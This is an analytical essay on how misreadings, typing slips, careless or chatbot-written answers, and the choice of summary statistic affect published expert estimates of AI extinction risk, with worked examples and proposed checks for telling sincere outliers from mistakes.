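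A respondent misreads the question if they count something much milder than it describes. Half of the 2023 sample had rated the eleven scenarios earlier in the survey, including one in which near-full automation "leaves most people economically powerless". About 47% thought this scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some of them may well have thought of it again when they reached the word "disempowerment". Someone who sees a 60% chance of mass unemployment and a 3% chance of the end of human control could then enter 60% and think they had answered the question.

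Grace and colleagues point out that the extinction questions and the "extremely bad" outcome had similar medians, which might suggest that people mostly thought of extinction or disempowerment when they read "extremely bad". This is weak evidence, because different events can have similar probabilities, and because so many people typed exactly 5% that the medians look more alike than the answers are.

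AI Impacts tried to prevent misreadings by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. Interviews like these find common misreadings more reliably than rare ones. If one person in 20 misunderstands a question, six interviews will miss the problem about 74% of the time, and 20 interviews will miss it about 36% of the time. Yet if 15% of the sample gave very high answers, a misreading by one person in 20 could account for a third of them.

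### A million deaths or $100 billion

An expert can also give a high answer without making a mistake, because the survey sets a low bar for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and before the second and third they saw how others had answered and why.

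The experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments continue as they are. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 12.8% for false information. Even assuming organisations and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was at least 5% for every risk.

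$100 billion is less than 0.1% of what the world economy produces in a year, so these numbers are much less surprising than they would be as estimates of extinction within five years. An expert could give a 60% chance of a catastrophe in this sense and a 0.1% chance of human extinction without contradiction. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of the XPT, which defined a catastrophe as requiring about 800 million deaths. Its participants' estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. The two studies asked different people three years apart, so the gap can't all be attributed to the definitions, but they are an obvious reason to expect a large one.

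Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts showed that some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage every year. But they left the next level down, "severe", ending at $10 billion, so an expert who expected losses of $50 billion had to choose between a box that was too low and one that was too high. The kinds of harm grouped at the same level may also not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Experts who agreed about the future could put different numbers in the same box because they had different harms in mind.

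The five levels also create the same pull toward equal shares. An expert with no idea how bad the harm would be might give each level 20%, and the two highest averages for catastrophic outcomes are 21.5% and 21.0%. Many experts surely had better reasons for their numbers, but it is hard to tell an average near 20% from one produced by experts who didn't know and split their answers evenly.

Experts will give numbers even when they don't understand what a survey wants. This happened with one of the 24 risks in a survey by Saeri and colleagues. The risk was harm to AI systems themselves, and the scale had no category for such harm. Experts wrote that the scale was difficult to apply, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts. They knew about the problem only because they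 had asked people to explain their answers.

Readers can make the results look worse by combining them. If 18 independent risks each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because they didn't ask for the joint probability and the risks are probably linked. For example, an AI that helps to build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks overlapped almost completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would not be much above 20%.

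A retelling can easily lose details. Their introduction, for example, says that forecasters in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the median for the AI experts alone. The superforecasters' median was far lower.

### A share of panellists is not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported one of its survey results in 2025. Its LEAP survey described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the chance that each scenario would occur.

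A reader objected that the experts had forecast something more like a share of the vote. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote could have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. The institute agreed and changed the report in November 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

The difference matters most for people with extreme views. Let $p$ be the probability that progress is rapid, $a$ the share of panellists who will choose "rapid" if it is, and $b$ the share who will choose it if it isn't. The share a respondent should expect is

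$$\text{expected share} = pa + (1-p)b$$

Suppose that $a$ is 80% and $b$ is 10%, because some panellists will disagree with the majority either way. Someone certain that progress will be rapid should then answer 80%, and someone certain that it won't be should answer 10%. An answer of 23% implies a probability of about 19% that progress will be rapid. Reading answers as probabilities therefore causes only a small error near the middle of the panel, but the format hides how confident the most confident people are. Some experts may also have given their own probability despite the wording, in which case the published average mixes answers to two different questions.

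Michael and colleagues avoided this problem in their survey of language researchers by first asking people whether they agreed with each statement, then asking them to guess what share of their colleagues would agree.

### Decimal points and upside-down boxes

Some people write probabilities as numbers between 0 and 1. If someone who believes the risk is 50% types 0.5 in a box meant for percentages, the answer is recorded as 0.5%. This mistake can make a high estimate look low, but it can't produce a high answer, because even someone certain of disaster would type 1, which would be recorded as 1%.

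Trying to correct the mistake could do more damage than the mistake itself. If a rule multiplied every answer below 1 by 100, a sceptic who typed 0.3 to mean 0.3% would be recorded as saying 30%. Grace and colleagues describe no such rule, but they do describe correcting another error of scale. When asked how many years it would take AI to reach a milestone, some people typed a date, such as 2033, instead of 10. Any answer between 2000 and 3000 was almost certainly a date, so the team subtracted the current year. An answer of 0.5 is harder to interpret because 0.5% and 50% are both common opinions about AI risk.

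The "1 in X" format allows a different mistake. Someone who means 5% but types 5 has answered 1 in 5, or 20%, while someone who means 50% but types 50 has answered 1 in 50, or 2%. The mistake raises estimates below 10% and lowers those above it. Like the decimal slip, it is possible but not documented.

A respondent who types the chance that humanity will be fine, instead of the chance of catastrophe, makes a larger error than any of these. A belief of 5% becomes 95%, and 10% becomes 90%. Since 5% and 10% are the most common beliefs, this mistake would put most people who made it at the top of the scale, where few other mistakes could put them. The word "extinction" in the question makes the mistake unlikely, but nobody knows how often it happens. If one respondent in 200 made it, the answers to the general question in 2023 would include six or seven false ones, most of them around 90% or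 95%.

Reversing the five outcome boxes would usually cause a smaller error. The outcomes run from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", so a person who assumes that the worst comes first swaps the two ends. In the 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median was 20% for the best outcome and 2% for the worst. Someone with those views who reversed the boxes would appear to put 20% on the worst. Only a person who meant to put 80% on "extremely good" would appear to put 80% on "extremely bad" through this mistake. A pessimist's reversal would lower the average for "extremely bad", but optimists are more common, so reversals would tend to raise it overall. The label of the last box gives human extinction as an example, which should prevent most of these mistakes.

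Grace and colleagues report that everyone who saw that question answered it, probably because the survey would not let them continue otherwise. Respondents with no opinion or no patience had to enter five numbers that added up to 100, which also invites carelessness.

### Careless and joking answers

Surveys of the general public contain some answers that respondents can't have meant. In 2022 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran an opt-in online poll, a type that recruits people through advertisements and websites and usually rewards them for each survey. Pew asked respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people and Hispanic adults* (2024), Pew reported that 12% of adults under 30 and 24% of Hispanic adults said yes, though the true share is practically zero.

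Pew gave a more serious example in the same article: in an opt-in poll from December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to its own panel, whose members it recruits by post from a random sample of addresses, 3% of that age group agreed. A 2020 Pew study estimated the share of bogus respondents at between 4% and 7% in several opt-in and crowdsourced samples and about 1% in panels recruited by address. The bogus respondents tended to say yes and to approve of whatever the question was about, rather than answer at random.

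Joke answers produce a similar pattern. In a large American study, many teenagers claimed on a school questionnaire to have an artificial limb, but later interviews at home showed that about 99% of those claims were false. The education researcher Joseph Cimpian calls such people "mischievous responders". They often give unusual answers to several questions, which can make rare things seem linked when they are not.

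The ESPAI should have fewer bogus respondents than an opt-in poll. Grace and colleagues sent each researcher a private link, so nobody could join by clicking on an advertisement or take the survey under several names. Respondents were also asked about their own field. Panels recruited by address are a closer comparison, and about 1% of their respondents are bogus, but nobody has measured the rate among AI researchers.

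The $50 payment could have made the survey's results more or less reliable. The survey took an estimated 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour, regardless of how carefully a respondent answered. In a pilot, the group offered the money responded at a substantially higher rate than the group that was not. Some of the extra respondents presumably had little interest in the subject. They make the sample more representative of the profession, but they also have less reason to think hard about each answer. Grace's team lists impossible and incomplete answers among those it removed from the 2023 data, but lists none removed for rushing.

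### Why random answers make rare things look common

Imagine a poll of 1,000 people in which 4% tick "yes" or "no" at random and everyone else tells the truth. If 1% of the population has a rare characteristic, about 10 of the honest respondents say yes. About 20 of the 40 random respondents also say yes, which makes 30 in total. The measured rate is therefore about 3%, three times the true rate, and two thirds of the yes answers are random.

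| True rate | Rate in the poll | Share of "yes" answers that are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 68% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% |

The random answers add the same 20 people to the yes count whether the characteristic is common or rare. This hardly matters when hundreds of others also say yes, but when almost nobody else does, those 20 make up most of the count. If 10 people in a thousand have a rare characteristic, 990 can wrongly say they have it and only 10 can wrongly say they don't.

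Errors in answering probability questions about rare events are lopsided. Someone who believes the risk is 1% can mistakenly answer at most one point too low, but up to 99 points too high. If every respondent believed the risk was 1% but 4% of them typed a random number from 0 to 100, the mean answer would be about 3%. About 2% of respondents would also appear to think catastrophe more likely than not, although none of them did.

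At that rate, random answers would account for about two percentage points of the ESPAI's tail on the general question, or roughly a seventh of it. They can't account for all of it. About half of random answers fall at 50% or above, so 30% of the sample would have to answer at random to produce the whole 15% tail, and about 9% of respondents would then have answered above 70%. But the 95th percentile in Kauk's reanalysis is 70%, so no more than about 5% did. Even if every answer above 70% were random, random answers could make up at most about 17% of the sample and a little over half of the tail. The real share must be far lower, because some researchers sincerely hold such views and because people who type a number without thinking are probably more likely to choose 50 than 83.

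Random answers are much less likely to create a high tail on the five-outcome question than on a question with a single box. If someone divides 100% among five boxes at random, with every possible division equally likely, the box for the worst outcome gets 50% or more only one time in 16. If 4% of a sample answered randomly, their answers would put only 0.25% of the sample at 50% or more for the worst outcome, compared with 2% on a single-box question. This explains a little of the difference between the two questions' high tails in 2023, but most of it must have other causes.

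### Answers written by language models

A respondent who wants $50 without the work can now have a language model fill in the survey. The political scientist Sean Westwood built a program to test this and described it in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025). The program answered as an invented person, kept its answers consistent with that person's age and education, and imitated human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks meant to catch careless people and bots. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such answers, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

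The ESPAI's private links keep strangers from taking the survey under invented identities, but they can't stop an invited researcher from having a chatbot answer the questions. AI researchers are especially well equipped to do this, and we don't know how many have.

Machine-written answers would probably not be unusually high. The models that Kauk questioned typically put the risk at about 10%. If respondents' chatbots did the same, they would add to the answers of exactly 10%, which are also common among humans.

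Extra answers of 10% can easily shift the median. If machines had written another 6% of the answers to the general question in 2023, all of them 10%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. Nothing suggests that this caused the rise in the median in December 2024, and the models available then may have given different numbers from those that Kauk tested. But a survey team that looked for machine-written answers only among the extremes would miss answers of 10%.

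## How can a sincere outlier be told from a mistaken answer?

An answer of 90% looks the same in the data whether the researcher believes it, misread the question or hit the wrong key. To tell these cases apart, a survey team needs more information from the same person. The table lists the main ways to get it, ordered roughly from least to most revealing about one person's answer.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
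|---|---|---|
| Think-aloud interviews before launch | Wording that many people misread | Rare misreadings, and who made them |
| Response times | Answers typed too fast for anyone to have read the question | Slow mistakes |
| Comprehension questions | A wrong event, condition or period | Typing slips and made-up numbers |
| Asking again later | Typing slips and made-up numbers | Misreadings that people repeat |
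| A second question on the same event | Typing slips and reversed scales | Misreadings that affect both answers |
| Logical checks | Answers that contradict each other | Which of the answers is wrong |
| Written reasons | A wrong event, condition or period | People who write nothing, or justify a slip |
| Showing the answer back in words | Typing slips and reversed scales | People who click past the message |
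| Follow-up interviews | Most mistakes | People who decline, or defend a slip |

### How people read the question

The think-aloud interviews described earlier let a team reword a confusing question before the survey starts. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team tested its new questions in several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others. But people probably read more carefully when a researcher is listening, and the interviews can't show which survey respondents later misread a question.

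Surveys can easily record how long respondents take to answer, but these times are hard to interpret. The general extinction question has 22 words, which take about five seconds to read at an ordinary pace, so someone who answers within two seconds has almost certainly not read it. Longer times reveal little, because a researcher who settled on 90% years ago may answer sooner than a colleague who is working out a number for the first time, and a slow respondent may have taken a break.

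A comprehension question can check whether respondents understood what they were asked. The survey could describe a future in which AI does nearly all the work and most people are poor, but elected governments still control the AI systems, and ask whether this counts as "severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who says yes has probably included mass unemployment in their estimate. Half of those who guess will pass a question with two options, but only one in 16 would pass two questions with four options each. Someone who passes can still have typed the wrong number.

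Asking people the same question again weeks later exposes numbers they typed by accident or made up on the spot, because few of them would give the same number twice. The gap must be long enough for them to forget their first answer, and nothing in the meantime should influence their second. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts three times but showed them other people's answers between rounds, so an expert who moved towards the group may have been correcting a mistake or conforming.

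AI Impacts may already have the data for a better retest. It invited authors from the same two machine-learning conferences in 2022 and 2023, so some people probably took both surveys, about fourteen months apart. If the team can still match each person's two responses, it could compare their answers to the five-outcome question. But only about 50 people put 50% or more on the worst outcome in 2022, and many of them may not have taken part again.

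### Two answers from one person

Everyone who finishes the ESPAI answers the five-outcome question and one of the three extinction questions. A researcher who puts 90% on extinction or disempowerment and 85% on "extremely bad" almost certainly meant both answers. If the same researcher puts only 2% on "extremely bad", one of the two numbers is probably a mistake.

The two answers need not match exactly. The questions differ in answer format and in whether they assume HLMI, and two of the extinction versions are narrower than the general one. They also cover different outcomes. "Extremely bad" can include a lasting dictatorship or widespread suffering with humans still in charge. Someone who expects AI to take over and treat people kindly might count that as disempowerment but not as extremely bad.

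Odds are a better measure of the gap between two answers than percentage points. An answer of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, 85% means 5.7 to 1, and 2% means 1 to 49. The odds differ by a factor of 1.6 between 90% and 85%, but 441 between 90% and 2%. In the earlier model of partition dependence, moving from one box to five turns 90% into 82%. The answer format can therefore explain the gap between 90% and 85%, but not the one between 90% and 2%.

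Requiring both answers to be at least 50% would be far too strict. By the earlier estimates, about 200 of the 1,321 people who got the general question in 2023 (15%) answered 50% or more. On the five-outcome question, only 2% or 3% of the whole sample put at least 50% on "extremely bad". AI Impacts assigned the extinction questions at random, so the share should be similar among these 1,321 people, which makes at most about 40. At least 160 of the 200 must then have put less than 50% on "extremely bad".

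These estimates are rough, but individual answers could help explain the gap. If most of those 160 people put between 20% and 45% on "extremely bad", the differences between the questions could explain much of it, but if most put 5% or less, a large part of the high tail is suspect.

The reports by AI Impacts and by Grace and colleagues compare the two questions only through medians, means and shares for whole groups, not person by person. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a further analysis, Adamczewski's *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). That analysis concentrated on how to turn each person's answers about dates into a curve and combine the curves. Its code is open-source and the anonymised answers are public, so pairing each person's two answers should take little work.

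### A worked example with invented rates

Suppose 2% of respondents sincerely believe the risk is 90% or more. Another 5% misread the question, and a fifth of those, or 1% of all respondents, answer 90% or more by mistake. An answer in this range is then twice as likely to be sincere as mistaken. These rates are invented, but they put 3% of the sample at 90% or more, which is compatible with the 2023 data, since no more than about 5% answered above 70% in Kauk's reanalysis.

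Now suppose that a sincere person has a 0.9 chance of also giving a high answer on "extremely bad" and a 0.05 chance of giving a low one. For a mistaken person, the chances are 0.15 and 0.7. Under Bayes' rule, a high answer multiplies the odds of sincerity by 0.9/0.15, or 6, and a low answer multiplies them by 0.05/0.7, or 1/14. In a survey of 2,000 people, the expected numbers are:

| Answer on "extremely bad" | Sincere | Mistaken | Odds of sincerity |
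|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| In between | 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Low | 2 | 14 | 1 to 7 |
| All who answered 90% or more on extinction | 40 | 20 | 2 to 1 |

The starting odds matter as much as the check. If 10% of respondents sincerely held such views instead of 2%, the odds of a sincere answer would start at 10 to 1, and a low answer on "extremely bad" would reduce them only to odds of 5 to 7.

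The example also assumes that a mistake on one question doesn't make a mistake on the other more likely. That is reasonable for someone who types the chance of survival into the single box by mistake, since they have no particular reason to reverse the five outcomes as well. But the assumption is wrong for someone who counts mass unemployment as both "disempowerment" and "extremely bad", because they will give two high answers that agree, just as a sincere pessimist would.

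The next table shows what happens if some mistaken people repeat their misreading and so answer the five-outcome question as sincere people do.

| Share of mistaken people who repeat the misreading | Odds after a high answer | Odds after a low answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 to 1 | 1 to 7 |
| One in five | 6 to 1 | 1 to 5.7 |
| Half | 3.4 to 1 | 1 to 3.8 |
| All | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

Adding more questions of the same kind would not help much. If half of the mistaken respondents repeat their misreading every time, they make up 0.5% of the sample, and their answers look exactly like those of the 2% who are sincere. However many times the survey rewords the question, the odds that a consistently extreme answer is sincere cannot rise above 4 to 1. Identifying the respondents who repeat their misreading takes a different kind of check.

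### Answers that contradict each other

Some pairs of answers cannot both be right. Extinction within the next 100 years cannot be more likely than extinction at any time, and extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. If someone gives 90% for the next 100 years and 40% for any time, at least one of the numbers is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

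The ESPAI can't use this check on its extinction questions because each respondent sees only one version. It could show some respondents two versions, several pages apart so that people don't adjust one answer to fit the other.

Grace and colleagues did apply such a rule to the questions about dates. They found falling probabilities from 38 of 711 people in 2022, as well as from the 206 people in 2023. They removed no answers from a pair of questions about what would happen within two years and within thirty years of HLMI, which almost 600 people answered in 2023. If they applied the same rule there, the layout may have helped people answer consistently, since each period had its own line and blank.

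These contradictions could also help test the extinction answers. If carelessness produces much of the high tail, the 206 people who gave falling probabilities should answer 50% or more on extinction unusually often. About half of them would have received the general question, on which roughly 15% of the whole sample answered 50% or more. A share of 30% among those hundred or so people would be clearly distinguishable from chance, but 18% would not.

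Another logical check combines the two questions about catastrophe with a person's view on HLMI. Let $h$ be the probability they give to HLMI ever existing, and $b$ their answer on "extremely bad". If they regard extinction and disempowerment as extremely bad, the highest answer they can consistently give to the general extinction question is

$$hb + (1-h)$$

The first part covers futures with HLMI, and the second covers futures in which weaker AI destroys humanity and HLMI never exists. If $b$ is 2%, a 90% answer on extinction is consistent with it only if $h$ is about 10% or less.

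Many respondents had already given answers that bear on $h$. In 2023, about 875 people gave dates by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Someone who typed an actual year for 90% seems to put $h$ at 90% or more, which would limit their answer on extinction to about 12%. However, respondents had to assume that science continues without major disruption, and they were estimating when HLMI would be feasible, not whether anyone would build it. A researcher who expects weaker AI to wipe out humanity first could therefore exceed that limit without contradicting themselves. This view is so unusual that the survey team would do well to ask whether the person holds it.

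### Asking people what they meant

Written reasons can reveal a misreading even when the respondent repeats it on every question. Someone who answers 80% and writes "most jobs will disappear" has described a different event from the one in the question. The ESPAI asks only a random subset of respondents to explain their answers, as AI Impacts notes, so most high answers come without a reason.

Reasons also reveal conditions that a number alone leaves out. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from several researchers. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.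 Williams's number is the highest of the three, but if he saw a 40% chance that neither would happen, and almost no risk otherwise, his overall estimate would be only about 28%.

Explaining an answer in full takes time, but a multiple-choice question can provide some of the same information quickly. Kauk asked each language model to choose the most likely main cause of a catastrophe from four categories, including loss of control over AI. A version for researchers could add the option "AI leaves most people without work". Anyone who chose it would probably have misread "disempowerment".

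Restating an answer in words works best for catching slips. After someone types 90, the survey could display, "You answered that human extinction or permanent disempowerment is nine times as likely to happen as not. Is that what you meant?" Someone who had typed the chance of survival would probably notice the mistake. So would someone who typed 0.5 to mean 50% and then read that they had given the catastrophe a 1 in 200 chance. Repeating the time limit in the message may also alert people who overlooked it.

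But people sometimes accept a statement they never made. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper questionnaire about moral issues, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had rated. When discussing their answers afterwards, 69% of participants missed at least one change, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked. A respondent might likewise confirm a mistaken 90%, or write a good explanation for it.

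The message could also pressure sincere people into lowering their answers, because "nine times likelier than not" sounds extreme. The survey should therefore show a message to everyone and record their answers both before and after. A change from 95% to 5% suggests a slip, but someone who moves from 90% to 75% may only be trying to seem reasonable.

Interviews after the survey provide the best evidence, because the interviewer can ask what the person thought the question meant, which events they counted, and whether they still stand by the number. The interviews would also take little time. If 3% of the people who answered the general question in 2023 gave 90% or more, there would be about 40 of them, and interviewing each for half an hour would take 20 hours.

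The interviews could give a misleading result if sincere and mistaken people agree to them at different rates. Suppose that 27 of those 40 people are sincere and 13 are mistaken, and that 60% of the sincere people but only 30% of the mistaken ones agree. The interviewer would meet about 16 sincere people and four mistaken ones, and would conclude that 80% of the high answers were sincere when the true figure was about 68%. A survey could reduce this problem by asking for consent to an interview before anyone sees the question.

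### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers to questions whose true answers nobody can check in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the other respondents will choose each option. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of people who chose answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and $y_j$ one person's own prediction for answer $j$. Someone who chooses $k$ receives

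$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The part before the plus sign is the information score, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The rest is the prediction score, weighted by the positive number $\alpha$. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

The table shows how to calculate the information score for the general extinction question. The actual shares are based on the 2023 results and the earlier estimate of the high tail, but the predictions are invented.

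| Answer | Actual share | Typical prediction | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| 10% to just under 50% | 32% | 40% | −0.22 |
| 50% or more | 15% | 8% | 0.63 |

A high answer scores best here because it is nearly twice as common as people predicted. Respondents don't know this when they answer, so they have to guess which option others will underestimate. Prelec recognized that people treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will therefore tend to expect more high answers than their colleagues do, so answering honestly gives them the best expected score. He proved that nobody can expect to score higher by lying if everyone else answers honestly, the sample is large, and people who hold the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else.

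The method is poorly suited to separating sincere outliers from mistaken ones. Everyone who chooses "50% or more" gets the same information score, whether they believe it or misread the question. People who misread a question usually answer it honestly as they understand it, so an incentive to be honest doesn't correct the mistake. The method's assumptions are also doubtful here, because safety researchers who give high estimates often know that most of their field disagrees. A group of activists who agreed to exaggerate could also raise their own scores by making high answers more common than others expected.

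Paying people according to their score could still discourage them from exaggerating on their own or typing a random number. The ESPAI pays everyone the same and doesn't ask respondents to predict how others will answer the extinction questions. Grace and colleagues did ask 671 people how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, and 10% said "a lot". Asking the same question about extinction would be useful even without scoring, because someone who answers 90% and says they hardly disagree with the typical researcher has either misjudged the field or had a different event in mind.

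### Inconsistent, surprising and near-zero answers

Sincere people often contradict themselves, so inconsistency alone is weak evidence of a mistake. Portfolio reports that forecasts for every task and for every occupation were still far apart in 2024, with a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. Different people answered the two questions, but many would presumably have contradicted themselves if they had answered both.

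The worked example changes a lot if this applies to extinction too. If sincere people had a 0.3 chance of giving a low answer on "extremely bad", instead of 0.05, such an answer would reduce the odds of sincerity only from 2:1 to about 6:7. An analyst can estimate how much inconsistency is normal by looking at people who gave ordinary numbers, such as 5% or 10%, and measuring the gap in odds between their two answers. Only a much larger gap among people who gave high answers would point to mistakes.

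An answer that seems absurd can still be sincere. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares says people often don't believe those who predict that everyone will die, but that he does think it the most likely outcome. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in the same article that scientific claims must be open to being proved or disproved. Her objection is about whether such a belief is justified, not whether anyone holds it. Similarly, proof that the true risk was 0.1% would not make a past answer of 90% less sincere. How likely an extreme answer is to be sincere depends on how many people hold that belief and how many give the same answer by mistake.

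Answers near zero need the same checks. If someone answers 1% for extinction and 40% for "extremely bad", the odds differ by a factor of 66, and that gap needs an explanation if the person also believes HLMI will probably be built. A team that looks for mistakes only among the high answers will lower the average even if mistakes are equally common at both ends.

The second-question check is weaker at the low end, however. In 2023, 42% of respondents put less than 5% on "extremely bad", so someone who typed 0 on extinction by mistake could easily give a low answer there too. If sincere sceptics always answered below 5% and mistaken people did so as often as everyone else, a low second answer would multiply the odds that the 0 was sincere by only 1/0.42, or about 2.4. Under similar assumptions, a high second answer would multiply the odds that a high first answer was sincere by about 30, because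 only 2% or 3% of the sample put 50% or more on "extremely bad". A survey team would usually have to ask someone who typed 0 what they meant.

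## How much do extreme answers change the average, the median and other summaries?

Survey teams could use follow-up checks to learn which extreme answers to trust, but the published averages include nearly every answer as submitted. The doubtful answers affect some summaries more than others.

Let $p_1, \dots, p_n$ be the answers of $n$ people, in order from lowest to highest. In symbols, the mean is

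$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

The median is $p_{(n+1)/2}$, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if $n$ is even. A trimmed mean leaves out the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest answers and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_i$$

The geometric mean of odds uses the odds $p/(1-p)$ instead of the probability, so 20% becomes 0.25, or 1 to 4. The analyst multiplies everyone's odds together, takes the $n$th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

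$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

Suppose ten people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20% and 99%. The table shows the four summaries for these answers and for three altered versions. The trimmed mean leaves out the lowest and highest answers.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
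| As given | 15.8% | 5% | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| Without the 99% | 6.6% | 5% | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| 99.99% instead of 99% | 15.9% | 5% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| One in a million instead of one 1% | 15.7% | 5% | 7.3% | 3.8% |

The person who answers 99% more than doubles the mean and the geometric mean of odds. If that person answers 99.99% instead, the mean hardly changes, because the answer rises by only about one percentage point. But the person's odds rise from 99 to 1 to 9,999 to 1, a factor of 101. The tenth root of 101 is about 1.6, so the pooled odds of all ten people rise by about 60%. Switching one answer from 1% to one in a million divides that person's odds by about 10,000 and the pooled odds by 2.5.

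The geometric mean of odds therefore depends heavily on distinctions that people find hard to make, such as the one between 99% and 99.99%. In a large survey, one person has little influence on it. If one of the 1,321 people who answered the general extinction question in 2023 had changed their answer from 1% to one in a million, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen by 0.7%. But if 5% of them had made that change, it would have fallen by more than a third, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities would have dropped by only 0.05 percentage points.

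### Answers of 0% and 100%

A single answer of 0% makes the product zero, and an answer of 100% means dividing by zero. If a survey contains both, the result is undefined. This happens with the general question in 2023, where the answers that Kauk reanalysed range from 0% to 100%.

Some analysts leave out answers of 0% and 100%. Dropping the zeros raises the result, because it removes the most sceptical people in the sample. Others replace these answers with values slightly above 0% or slightly below 100%, and the values they choose can change the result substantially. If a share $z$ of the sample answered zero, the pooled odds are proportional to the replacement odds raised to the power $z$. Replacing zeros with one in a million instead of 0.5% divides the pooled odds by 1.5 if 5% of people answered zero, and by 8.4 if 25% did. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*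 gives the 25% figure for the five-outcome question.

Grace and colleagues had a similar problem elsewhere in the 2023 survey. They asked people how far their area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it, then used the answers to project when it would get there. Three people answered 0, which would have meant dividing by zero, so the team replaced those answers with about a billionth of a percent. For someone with five years in the area, that projects more than 500 billion years to human-level ability. The three answers would have made a mean useless, but they did no harm because the team reported the median projection, 19 years.

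The team also recorded "never" as 100 million years on questions that asked for a date. About 875 people gave dates for fixed probabilities of HLMI, so a single "never" would add over 100,000 years to their mean. The team compared 2022 with 2023 using Yuen's test, which compares trimmed means. The trimmed mean of the time until HLMI had an even chance of being feasible fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4).

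### Four summaries of the 2023 answers

The open data would allow an exact calculation of every summary for the general extinction question. For a rough calculation from the published figures, suppose that out of every 100 respondents, 8 answered 0%, 3 answered 0.1%, 14 answered 1%, 8 answered 2%, 20 answered 5%, 15 answered 10%, 12 answered 20%, 5 answered 30%, 8 answered 50%, 4 answered 70% and 3 answered 90%.

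These invented answers match the published mean (16.2%), median (5%) and share of answers at 10% or more (47%). Their middle 90% runs from 0% to 70%, as in Kauk's reanalysis, and their standard deviation is 22 points, close to the real 23. They leave out the few answers of 100%.

| Summary | All answers | Without answers of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.2% | 7.9% |
| Trimmed mean (10% off each end) | 11.5% | 6.6% |
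| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros left out | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros counted as 0.5% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds, zeros counted as one in a million | 3.6% | 1.8% |

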